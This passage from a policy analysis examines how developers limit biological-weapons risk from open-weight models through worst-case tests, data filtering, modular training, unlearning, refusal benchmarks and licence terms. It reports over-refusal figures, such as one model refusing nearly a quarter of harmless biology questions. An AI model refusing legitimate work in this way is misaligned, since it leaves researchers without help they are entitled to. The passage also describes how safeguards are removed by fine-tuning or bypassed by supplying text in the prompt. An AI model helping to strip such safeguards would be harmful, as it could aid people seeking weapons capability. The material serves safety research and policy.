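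A developer could not reuse the comparison with o3 today. OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds for biology, then between January and July 2026 open models would have matched ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High. CAISI's overall rating of GLM-5.2 fits that timing, though it is not specific to biology.

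An open model that outscores o3 has not necessarily crossed the High threshold, but its developer can't use a comparison with o3 to show that it is below the threshold, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The developer would need more direct evidence, such as a trial with novices, or a comparison with a newer model that somebody had convincingly shown to be safe. Fewer recent models will be suitable for that comparison as closed developers increasingly treat their best models as High. OpenAI warned in its paper on gpt-oss that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that safe releases would then probably require new methods.

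A different weakness of comparing a model with other open models is that the permitted level of capability can rise with each release. For example, OpenAI first compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on SecureBio's benchmarks. During the testing, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Once OpenAI added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out, although it was as capable as before.

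If every developer were allowed to publish a model that scores four points higher than the best open model, five successive releases would raise the best open score by 20 points. Each developer could truthfully call its addition small, and the least cautious developer would set the baseline for the others.

The comparison is still useful for judging marginal risk, but a developer also needs a fixed limit. Without one, the developer could justify almost any level of danger through a series of small increases. OpenAI recommended considering both the comparison and a fixed limit, and gpt-oss passed both tests.

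Meta's policy is less exposed to this problem. When Meta chooses which outcomes to guard against, it asks whether people could already cause them with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so a rival's new model does not change the answer. Meta also compares each model with similar ones, but mainly to decide what to test and to put the results in context.

### What developers have published since

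Paskov and colleagues' review suggested that few developers have published a test like OpenAI's. One reason may be the computation involved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that tests that tamper with a model require so much computation that they are hard to repeat across the thousands of models now available. A well-funded developer can run one on its own model before release, but a hosting site could hardly run one on every modified copy that users upload.

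Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, citing the model's potential for harmful as well as beneficial use. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for others, but they give no biological results for the model, and three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai. Their account shows that Z.ai took precautions, but outsiders can't use it to check whether the model was below a biological threshold.

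Meta has promised more. Its policy requires a report with every frontier model, open or closed, that covers risk assessments, test results and the reasons for release. If Meta later opens a closed model, it must promptly update the report. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes a section on chemical and biological risks. Meta may redact details, but a report of this kind would still show which threshold the company applied and what evidence it used.

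### What two proposals from 2026 would add

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework would require a worst-case test for frontier models with open weights. Developers would also compare each model with existing ones and sort it into one of three zones. A green model can go straight to open release because its risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone removes its safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, perhaps with access for vetted researchers first. If a model crosses a red line, its developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

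This gives developers more choices than publishing or withholding, much like the tiers Özcan and colleagues proposed. Staged access in the yellow zone gives outside experts time to find problems, but a model that was tolerable only because access was controlled is no safer when the developer later publishes the weights.

Tse and colleagues address the gradual rise in risk by asking developers to review from time to time whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold, and to repeat the affected tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or form of release. But the problem could return because they recommend the most demanding tests for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter tests for models well below that level. As closed models improve, a model with a fixed level of dangerous ability would qualify for lighter tests, even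 though it could help an attacker just as much as before. The red lines would have to prevent this, and the developer decides whether its model has crossed them. The final threshold depends on an overall judgement about the model, its possible users and society's defences, so two careful developers could reach different answers.

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University published in August 2026, deals with how developers define the attacker before testing. Zhang argues that they often leave the attacker vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. He proposes that they describe the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. The description would cover six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time.

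For gpt-oss, OpenAI specified the attacker's technical skill, infrastructure and budget, but not how many people the attacker had or how long they could work. The High threshold is about a novice, while the attacker who retrains the model is an expert with perhaps a million dollars to spend. The test is therefore relevant to the threshold only if the expert passes the altered model on to novices. Tse and colleagues consider that likely enough to plan for, since a professional team could remove a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download.

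A clearer test would need two profiles, one for whoever alters the model and another for whoever uses it. Developers could then argue openly about whether to assume a budget of ten thousand dollars or ten million, and readers could tell whether two companies' results differed because of their models or their assumptions. Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that followed his method exactly would still have to set its own threshold.

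## Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

A developer can run a worst-case test on a model only after paying for most of its training. If the model is too dangerous, teaching it to refuse won't make the weights safe to publish, because users can remove the refusals. A developer that wants to publish the weights therefore has a reason to leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI did to some extent with gpt-oss.

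If leaving dangerous biology out of the training data works well enough, the developer can keep a model below a capability threshold and publish it on the same terms as before. A limit on biological-weapons knowledge would then change the training data without restricting the licence or the release.

### How a filter works

A large language model learns from hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for people to check. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a filter for a collection of this size and published the details in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team came mainly from AISI and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models.

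The researchers first defined the hazardous topics, using a stand-in called WMDP-Bio rather than collecting real instructions for making weapons. WMDP-Bio is a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The questions come with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, and a language model extracted key terms from these documents to form a blocklist.

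A program then searched all the training data and flagged any document that contained at least two of the terms. This simple text search takes little compute, and it let through more than 91% of the documents without further review.

Many of the flagged documents were about ordinary biology. To keep these in the training data, the researchers trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous text from harmless text that used the same words. A developer can run flagged documents through a classifier like this one or drop them all. Dropping them all is stricter but loses more harmless text.

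The researchers tried both. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used higher-quality and more specialised text. The strong filter dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. For comparison, they trained another model on the unfiltered data.

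The filtering classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training a model did, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

The last step was to test the models' knowledge. The original WMDP-Bio questions were a poor test, because a model that always picked the longest of the four answers would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone, and also made a harder version that never showed the models the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

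The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, and on high-school and college biology. But the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of these tests because the questions overlapped too much with the material they were trying to remove. The result is reassuring for a student or a family doctor, but it is weak evidence of how useful a filtered model would be to a virologist.

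### Why unlearning is weaker

A developer can also train a model on unfiltered data and try to remove the dangerous knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning has the advantage of working on existing models. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a leading unlearning method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text. The two approaches performed about equally well as long as nobody altered the weights.

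The filtered and unlearned models behaved differently once the researchers trained them further, as anyone can with published weights. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps of training meant to undo them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the hazardous topics, more than ten times as much as the unlearned ones. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapted an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore undo the safeguard by accident.

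Unlearning probably hides knowledge without removing it from the weights, so a little training brings it back. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it imagined an attacker who could spend up to seven figures on computing, far more than this would take. Good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would presumably take more expertise to assemble.

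Filtering is therefore most useful against individuals and small groups who could not assemble such a collection. It would do less to help a developer pass a worst-case test in which the attacker already has the data.

Another weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information in the prompt, without training the model further. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person with the same search engine could find it too, so the model might add little. This argument is convincing when one paper contains the answer, but less so when a user needs help combining many papers or spotting a mistake.

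Circuit breaking made the models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt, so a developer has some reason to combine it with filtering. No combination withstood every attack the researchers tried. They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology, but this mostly failed and sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

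*Deep Ignorance* trained small models and stopped once they answered about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. To measure the effect of filtering on a leading model, a developer would have to train it twice, with and without the filter, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Researchers instead train a series of small models and look for a trend.

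Filtering has so far become more effective as models grow, as Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They treated medicine as the unwanted subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, a developer using the filtered data would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match the unfiltered model on medical text.

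Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, left medical text out of the training data and also adjusted the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker would then have needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. This suggests that a developer can do more than filter, provided it acts during the main training and not afterwards.

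Medicine is convenient for experiments because there is so much text about it, but no developer would want to sell a model without medical knowledge. A real filter would have to remove a much smaller subject surrounded by useful material, and these results do not show how well that would work.

Outsiders also know little about what developers of large models do. By August 2025, several had said that they filtered their data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that the organisation supplied datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that were used directly in the design of several frontier models. Outsiders can't easily judge from this how much dangerous knowledge those models lack.

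### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering gives every user of a model the same gaps. A developer that wanted to publish a model without advanced virology and offer vaccine laboratories a version with it would need to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both from one training run. The technology company AE Studio carried out the research with Anthropic.

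Their method, called GRAM, adds small groups of extra parameters to each layer of the network. Each group is a module for one dual-use subject, and the rest of the network is the core. The output of a layer is a sum:

output = core + (m₁ × module 1) + (m₂ × module 2) + …

Each *m* is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, about half in the main experiment. The knowledge therefore collects mostly in the module. If virology text never updated the core, the separation would be cleaner, but the complete model would be worse at virology. Ordinary text always updates the core, and the researchers sometimes switch on a module at random during this training so that the core learns to work with or without it.

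After training, the developer can delete a module, which removes most of what the model knows about that module's subject. With four modules, each kept or deleted, the developer can choose among 16 versions of the model.

Roland and colleagues measured the result by how much normal training would have produced the same performance. A score of 0.65 on a subject means the model does as well as an ordinary one did 65% of the way through its training. They first tried this on children's stories sorted by topic. On topics whose modules were switched on, GRAM averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for models trained separately on filtered data. Stories about deadlines, one of the deleted topics, scored 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering. Neither score is close to zero, presumably because a model can learn a lot about stories with deadlines from other stories. The same may be true of biology. Anthropic's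 *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. GRAM also did about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. When the researchers labelled only part of the dual-use data, GRAM removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering did. This could be an advantage, since any developer's labels will miss some documents.

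The evidence that GRAM resists hostile training is weaker than the evidence that filtering does. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted subjects by training on about half a million tokens, compared with about 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker would recover some of the ability. They measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on practical tasks.

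With GRAM, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Where ordinary biology ends

All of these methods require someone to decide which biology is dangerous. SecureBio's researchers tried to do this in BioTIER, the safeguard test that Meta refers to in its policy. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the test's 542 questions and sorted them into three sets (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026).

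| Set | What it covers | Questions | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow range of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Leave out of training data and refuse general users |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Answer only verified scientists |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Always answer |

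Marshall and colleagues want developers to filter out only the Catastrophe Avoidance material, which they describe as a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed far more. O'Brien and colleagues, who built them, preferred to remove too much rather than miss something. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage, it cleared nearly half of them. O'Brien and colleagues think better classifiers could reduce the number of harmless documents removed.

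Results from 52 models show how hard it is for developers to make a model refuse dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, refused 96.4% of the questions that a model should refuse for general users, but also 23.7% of the harmless ones. Its mistakes clustered in subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or biosafety, so they would most affect researchers who work in those subjects. Most of the other models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but many of them also answered most of the dangerous ones.

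Models also differed in which questions they refused. Only 10 of the 398 questions that called for a refusal were consistently refused by all 52 models. On one of the most dangerous themes, most models answered every question they should have refused, and the four most cautious models answered up to 83% of them. Developers that overlook a theme when deciding what their models should refuse may well overlook it when filtering training data too.

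Developers can make a model refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its handling of the harmless ones barely changed. But the rise coincided with a jump in refusals by the filters around the model, which Google runs on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add such filters to downloaded copies.

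A mistake in a training filter is also harder to correct than a mistaken refusal. If a closed model wrongly refuses a vaccine researcher, its developer can adjust the filter or exempt that person. If the model never learned the subject, it lacks that knowledge for every user until the developer retrains it. The Biomedical DURC material is therefore the hardest to decide about for a developer that publishes weights. The developer must either make it available to everyone or withhold it even from verified scientists who have good reason to want it. A researcher could make up some of the loss by putting the relevant papers into the prompt, since filtered models use supplied text well, but an attacker could do the same.

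BioTIER cannot show whether a filter has worked, because its graders check whether a model gives the substance of what the user asked for, not whether the answer is right. A model that knew nothing about a dangerous subject but answered confidently would look unsafe.

A high refusal rate can also make a model look safe when its protection would not last. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam, with about 500 billion parameters. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a rate of 88.9% for refusing harmful requests or steering away from them, averaged across conversation turns and categories of harm. That figure does not show whether Beam lacks dangerous knowledge or only refuses to share it, and users can remove refusals from a model whose weights are published.

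*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the techniques that remove hazardous science can also remove historical events or political viewpoints. Someone who filters or manipulates a public dataset could influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. This is a reason for developers to say what they remove, at least in broad terms. However, a complete list of the removed documents would show an attacker what to read. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the data they had filtered out.

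### Biological design models

Biological design models do not hold conversations, so teaching them to refuse dangerous requests is less practical. Their developers also usually publish the weights. When these developers have added a safeguard, it has often been data filtering.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants). The developers of ESM3, a protein model, removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data of its open version. Both teams wanted to make their model less useful to someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

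The open version of ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but lost little accuracy on other proteins. Such predictions have peaceful uses, such as judging whether a new variant might escape a vaccine, so the filtering also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The loss in Evo 2 is harder to measure because there is no unfiltered version to compare it with.

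Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison for another protein model, ESM-2, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from AISI, SecureBio and Oxford, trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Their broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries in the database.

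The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match. Removing all viral proteins from the largest model's training data lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed it on other proteins. But most of the drop came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no change. On a more general test, the effect was greatest for viruses that infect people but are not among the pathogens of concern. A developer that looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that it had removed an ability the model largely kept for the viruses the developer was most worried about.

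The filter made more difference in larger models, as it did in the studies of language models. Between the smallest and largest versions, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. Filtered models still improved with size, though more slowly. If a limit is set at a fixed level of ability, a large enough filtered model could therefore reach it.

In later tests, including Maiwald and colleagues' own, modest further training on the excluded kinds of data restored much of the lost ability. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* calls filtering a useful first step but "not a complete defense". Maiwald and colleagues add that their tests measure skill at viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how that skill translates into an ability to cause harm.

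Most design models lack even this much protection. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards in 3.2% of the models it surveyed. Over half of the models with safeguards are large language models. Among the most advanced language models, 95% have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of biological models that are not language models. About 58% of the surveyed models have open code for running them and 46% share their training data, while open weights are less common than either.

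An earlier survey produced a similar figure. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of Bengio and colleagues' report, notes that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. So for nearly all of these tools, concern about biological weapons has not yet changed the training data or the release.

### Grading the data instead of the model

If someone with the missing data can restore what a filter removed, lasting protection depends on who can get that data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories. The more a type of data is likely to contribute to dangerous abilities in a model trained on it, the higher its level and the stricter the controls on access would be.

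The idea grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists had discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) presented the proposal to a wider scientific audience in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*.

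Experiments with ESM-2 give the proposal some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the effect was largely limited to those families, and the models did not readily compensate by learning from others. A government could in principle control data on a few dangerous families without much changing models' performance on the rest of biology.

Most of the relevant protein data is already public and, like published model weights, cannot be recalled. The Biosecurity Data Levels are therefore aimed at new data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers. They would do little to limit what a model can learn from existing databases, but they could matter more as laboratories produce larger and more informative datasets.

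Controls on data would also affect model releases. A developer that trained a model on restricted data would presumably have to restrict the model too, because the weights would contain some of the same information, while a developer that used only unrestricted data could go on publishing its weights. Academic groups would have to choose between restricted data and open release more often than the large AI companies, since they build many of the specialised models and are used to publishing everything.

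AI agents could weaken these controls. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), AI systems may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public papers and datasets, and may help users recreate abilities that a developer had filtered out. Restoring those abilities takes data and some machine-learning skill, and an agent could supply part of that skill.

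People who favour managed access to data disagree about its scope and purpose. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers it an open question whether controls on data linked to human pathogens would be enough, or whether they would have to cover much more of biology. It favours tiers of access over an all-or-nothing rule. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo for the research consortium EBRC, presents managed access partly as a way to help innovation. American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems, and a common framework could make it easier for approved researchers to use.

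Delay would do the most harm in an epidemic, when laboratories in many countries need data on a new virus at once. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this problem while praising the proposal in *Science*. In early 2020, vaccine and test developers started work within days of the first public genome sequence. Requiring each of them to apply for access would have slowed them unless outbreak data could be released immediately, and data released that way would also be available for training models.

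## What a licence can forbid, and whom it binds

A developer with an inadequate data filter, or none, could respond to a limit on biological-weapons knowledge by changing the model's licence instead. A new clause takes almost no effort to write, leaves the model's useful knowledge of biology intact, and lets the developer keep publishing the weights. How much protection it adds depends on whom it binds and whether anyone can enforce it.

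### What the licences forbid

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both written for ordinary software, forbid almost nothing. They let anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the licensed material, as long as copies keep certain notices. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K2 model under a *Modified MIT License* (2025) that keeps the standard MIT permission to deal in the software "without restriction". In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive licences like these.

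Responsible-AI licences grant similar freedoms but add a list of forbidden uses. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people could assemble such a licence from ready-made clauses (*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*). In the 308 licences people made, they least often chose clauses forbidding activities that risk death or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to imagine a text model contributing to such harm.

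The share of models under these licences may be falling. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) reports that they were the second most common type on Hugging Face in January 2024, after their share had grown from almost nothing to over 20% in 18 months. McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1% of licensed models by May 2025, even though they included company licences such as Meta's. The number of models under these licences had still grown, because the site had grown so much.

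Some companies write their own licence and attach an acceptable use policy. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has the most explicit biological clause of the policies for the main open-weight model families. It prohibits using the model for "materials or activities that are subject to" several laws, including the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. That Act makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon. Other clauses prohibit developing illegal weapons and removing the model's safety measures.

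Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers older versions of its open model Gemma, doesn't name biological weapons. It does prohibit helping anyone commit a crime, generating terrorist content and giving instructions for making illegal substances, so someone who used Gemma to make a biological weapon would breach it. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has no weapons clause either, but Moonshot AI requires users to obey applicable laws, so using the model to make a biological weapon would also be a breach. Naming biological weapons makes a licence clearer, but it forbids little that a general ban on crime doesn't already cover.

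### Why open-source licences do not restrict uses

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves software licences, maintains the Open Source Definition, under which a licence may not discriminate against any field of endeavour. A licence that bans weapons work therefore does not meet the definition, and neither does one that bans advertising or medical research.

The rule comes from the free-software tradition, whose first principle is that anyone may run a program for any purpose. It also saves work for developers, who often combine hundreds of components and would have to check the terms of each one if its author could forbid particular uses. But the rule makes no exception for uses that almost everyone condemns.

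Some developers try to combine an open licence with limits on use. Alibaba releases most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and publishes a separate usage policy on its website. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy, because the licence grants broad rights without conditions on use, sets out every condition for redistribution and doesn't require users to accept anything. They also found that Qwen's model cards, the documentation pages that accompany the downloads, never mention the policy. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could therefore reasonably claim not to know the policy exists.

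Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 for models, with a use policy as part of the licence. This would remove the contradiction, but the licence would no longer meet the definition of open source.

### How the licences have changed

The table lists the licence terms of the main open-weight model families. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model licences on his blog, documented several of the changes to these terms.

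| Family | Licence | Change | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | K3, July 2026: own licence | Tighter. K2 had the MIT licence plus a requirement that large businesses display its name | None in the licence |
| GLM (Z.ai) | MIT, as of July 2025 | None reported | – |
| DeepSeek | V3: own licence with use restrictions; R1: MIT | Looser from V3 to R1 | None reported |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Mostly Apache 2.0, with a separate usage policy | None reported for the open models | – |
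| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4, April 2026: Apache 2.0 | Looser. Earlier versions had Google's own terms and use policy | Autonomy, control and clarity for developers |
| Meta's open models | Muse Glimmer, August 2026: Apache 2.0 | Looser. Llama 4 had Meta's own licence and use policy | None reported for the licence itself |
| Mistral | Devstral 2, December 2025: modified MIT that excludes large companies; Devstral Small 2: Apache 2.0 | Varies by model | None reported |
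| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | NVIDIA's own open model licence | None reported | – |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy | None reported | – |

The DeepSeek entry is based on McDuff and colleagues. Chae and colleagues instead say that DeepSeek's own licence, which prohibits military use, covers all its models except the distilled ones.

Google and Meta have both dropped restrictions on use. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers can now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", and does not mention biological risk. Google still restricts uses where it can monitor them. A reply to Dawid_M's developer forum post, *GEMMA API. Important question*, explained that people who use Gemma 4 through Google's servers must follow a prohibited use policy, but people who download the weights do not. Google's open health models have their own prohibited use policy.

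Meta released its open-weight model Muse Glimmer under what Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called "a clean Apache 2.0 license". The hosting company Baseten says on its page *Meta AI* that a usage policy also applies. If so, Meta's licence and policy may conflict in the same way as Alibaba's.

Competition probably explains more of Meta's change than safety does. In April 2025 Willison had argued that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because developers could choose good models with simpler terms. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) relays a report that Meta wanted to win developers back from Chinese rivals. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI.

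When developers have tightened their licences, the new terms have concerned revenue and commercial use. A business that sells access to Kimi K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. The newsletter Interconnected called this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. BestHub, a technology site, reports that another Chinese developer, MiniMax, forbids commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2 excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

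None of these developers attributed a licence change to biological risk. In the year after the leading laboratories reported that their models often outperformed human experts in biology, two of the largest American developers removed restrictions that would have covered weapons work. This is evidence, though not conclusive, against the idea that concern about biological weapons leads developers to tighten licences. Muse Glimmer and the largest Gemma 4 model have only about 30 billion parameters each, and their developers may have thought them too weak for a weapons clause to matter.

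### Who can enforce a clause

Normally only the developer can sue over a breach, because the licence is an arrangement between the developer and the user. A member of the public who feared that someone was misusing Llama could tell Meta or the police but would have no claim under the licence.

The developer could sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, but both claims have weaknesses. Copyright protects human authorship, while an automatic training process sets a model's weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, conclude that weights may therefore fall outside copyright. If they do, anyone can copy them without the developer's permission, and a licence based on copyright could forbid little. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, treat the matter as open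 and consider whether weights are a compressed copy of the training data, in which case some of the rights might belong to the people who wrote that data.

A contract doesn't depend on copyright, but it binds only users who have agreed to it. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which still cover the older versions, any use of the model counts as acceptance. Chae and colleagues note that American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user had some notice of them. A developer has a better case against people who had to click to accept the terms before downloading.

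A developer that won a court case over a breach of its licence might still achieve little. Google can end a user's rights under the Gemma terms, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no practical way to do so on a computer someone else controls.

The developer first has to discover the breach. Meta gives an email address for reporting violations of its Llama policy, so it depends largely on other people noticing them. McDuff and colleagues found that tools for checking whether users respect these clauses are "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect a certain piece of licensed code in a program, but they are much worse at showing what someone uses it for. Someone developing a biological weapon would also try to hide the work, and could run the model on a machine with no internet connection.

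### What happens to modified copies

People who download a model often modify it and publish the result, so a licence's restrictions also have to bind those who receive the new version. Google requires anyone who redistributes an older Gemma model, or a modified version, to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user and to supply a copy of its terms. The requirement also covers models trained to imitate Gemma.

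Restrictions can therefore accumulate. NVIDIA offers one model on its servers under its own licence and also lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy. A user would have to read all four documents to find out what they forbid.

Many people who build on a model drop its licence restrictions. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that modified versions tend to have more permissive licences than the originals, sometimes in breach of the original terms. For instance, models under a Llama 3 licence tend to be ancestors of models under Apache 2.0.

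In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for programs that ran a model from Hugging Face, then compared each program's licence with the model's. In 35.5% of cases, the program's developers had replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. For models with AI-specific licences, which usually restrict use, only 0.4% of the programs using them kept a licence of that type.

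Developers may put a different licence on their own code as long as they also include the model's original terms, and the categories behind Jewitt and colleagues' 0.4% figure may not capture every way of doing that. The study also measured licence paperwork rather than misuse, and almost all of these programs presumably have nothing to do with weapons. It still suggests that a weapons clause is often missing from the paperwork after one or two steps of reuse, whatever its legal status.

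Someone who republishes a Gemma derivative under Apache 2.0 has no right to remove Google's restrictions. But the next person to download it may see only the Apache licence. Google would struggle to show that this person had agreed to its restrictions, and its remaining claim, for copyright infringement, might fail.

### Old copies and new terms

A developer that becomes worried about biological risk can put stricter terms on its next model, but this normally doesn't change the terms on models it has already released. Chae and colleagues describe the rights that open-source licences grant as perpetual and irrevocable. If Google put a weapons clause on Gemma 5, people could keep using and sharing Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Likewise, when Google moved to the looser terms of Apache 2.0, the older Gemma models remained under their old terms.

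A developer can change its terms more easily if the licence refers to a separate policy. Google reserves the right to update its Gemma use policy, so it might try to add a clause on biological weapons that covers models people have already downloaded. It is doubtful that the clause would bind someone who accepted an earlier version and never saw the new one, because courts are reluctant to enforce terms that nobody noticed.

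### Enforcement so far

Hugging Face has removed at least one model because of a use restriction. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Hugging Face's staff took it down, saying that its political purpose violated a custom licence on one of its components. The case shows that a use restriction can still have an effect after modification. But the model was public and its description made its purpose obvious, which would hardly be true of a weapons project.

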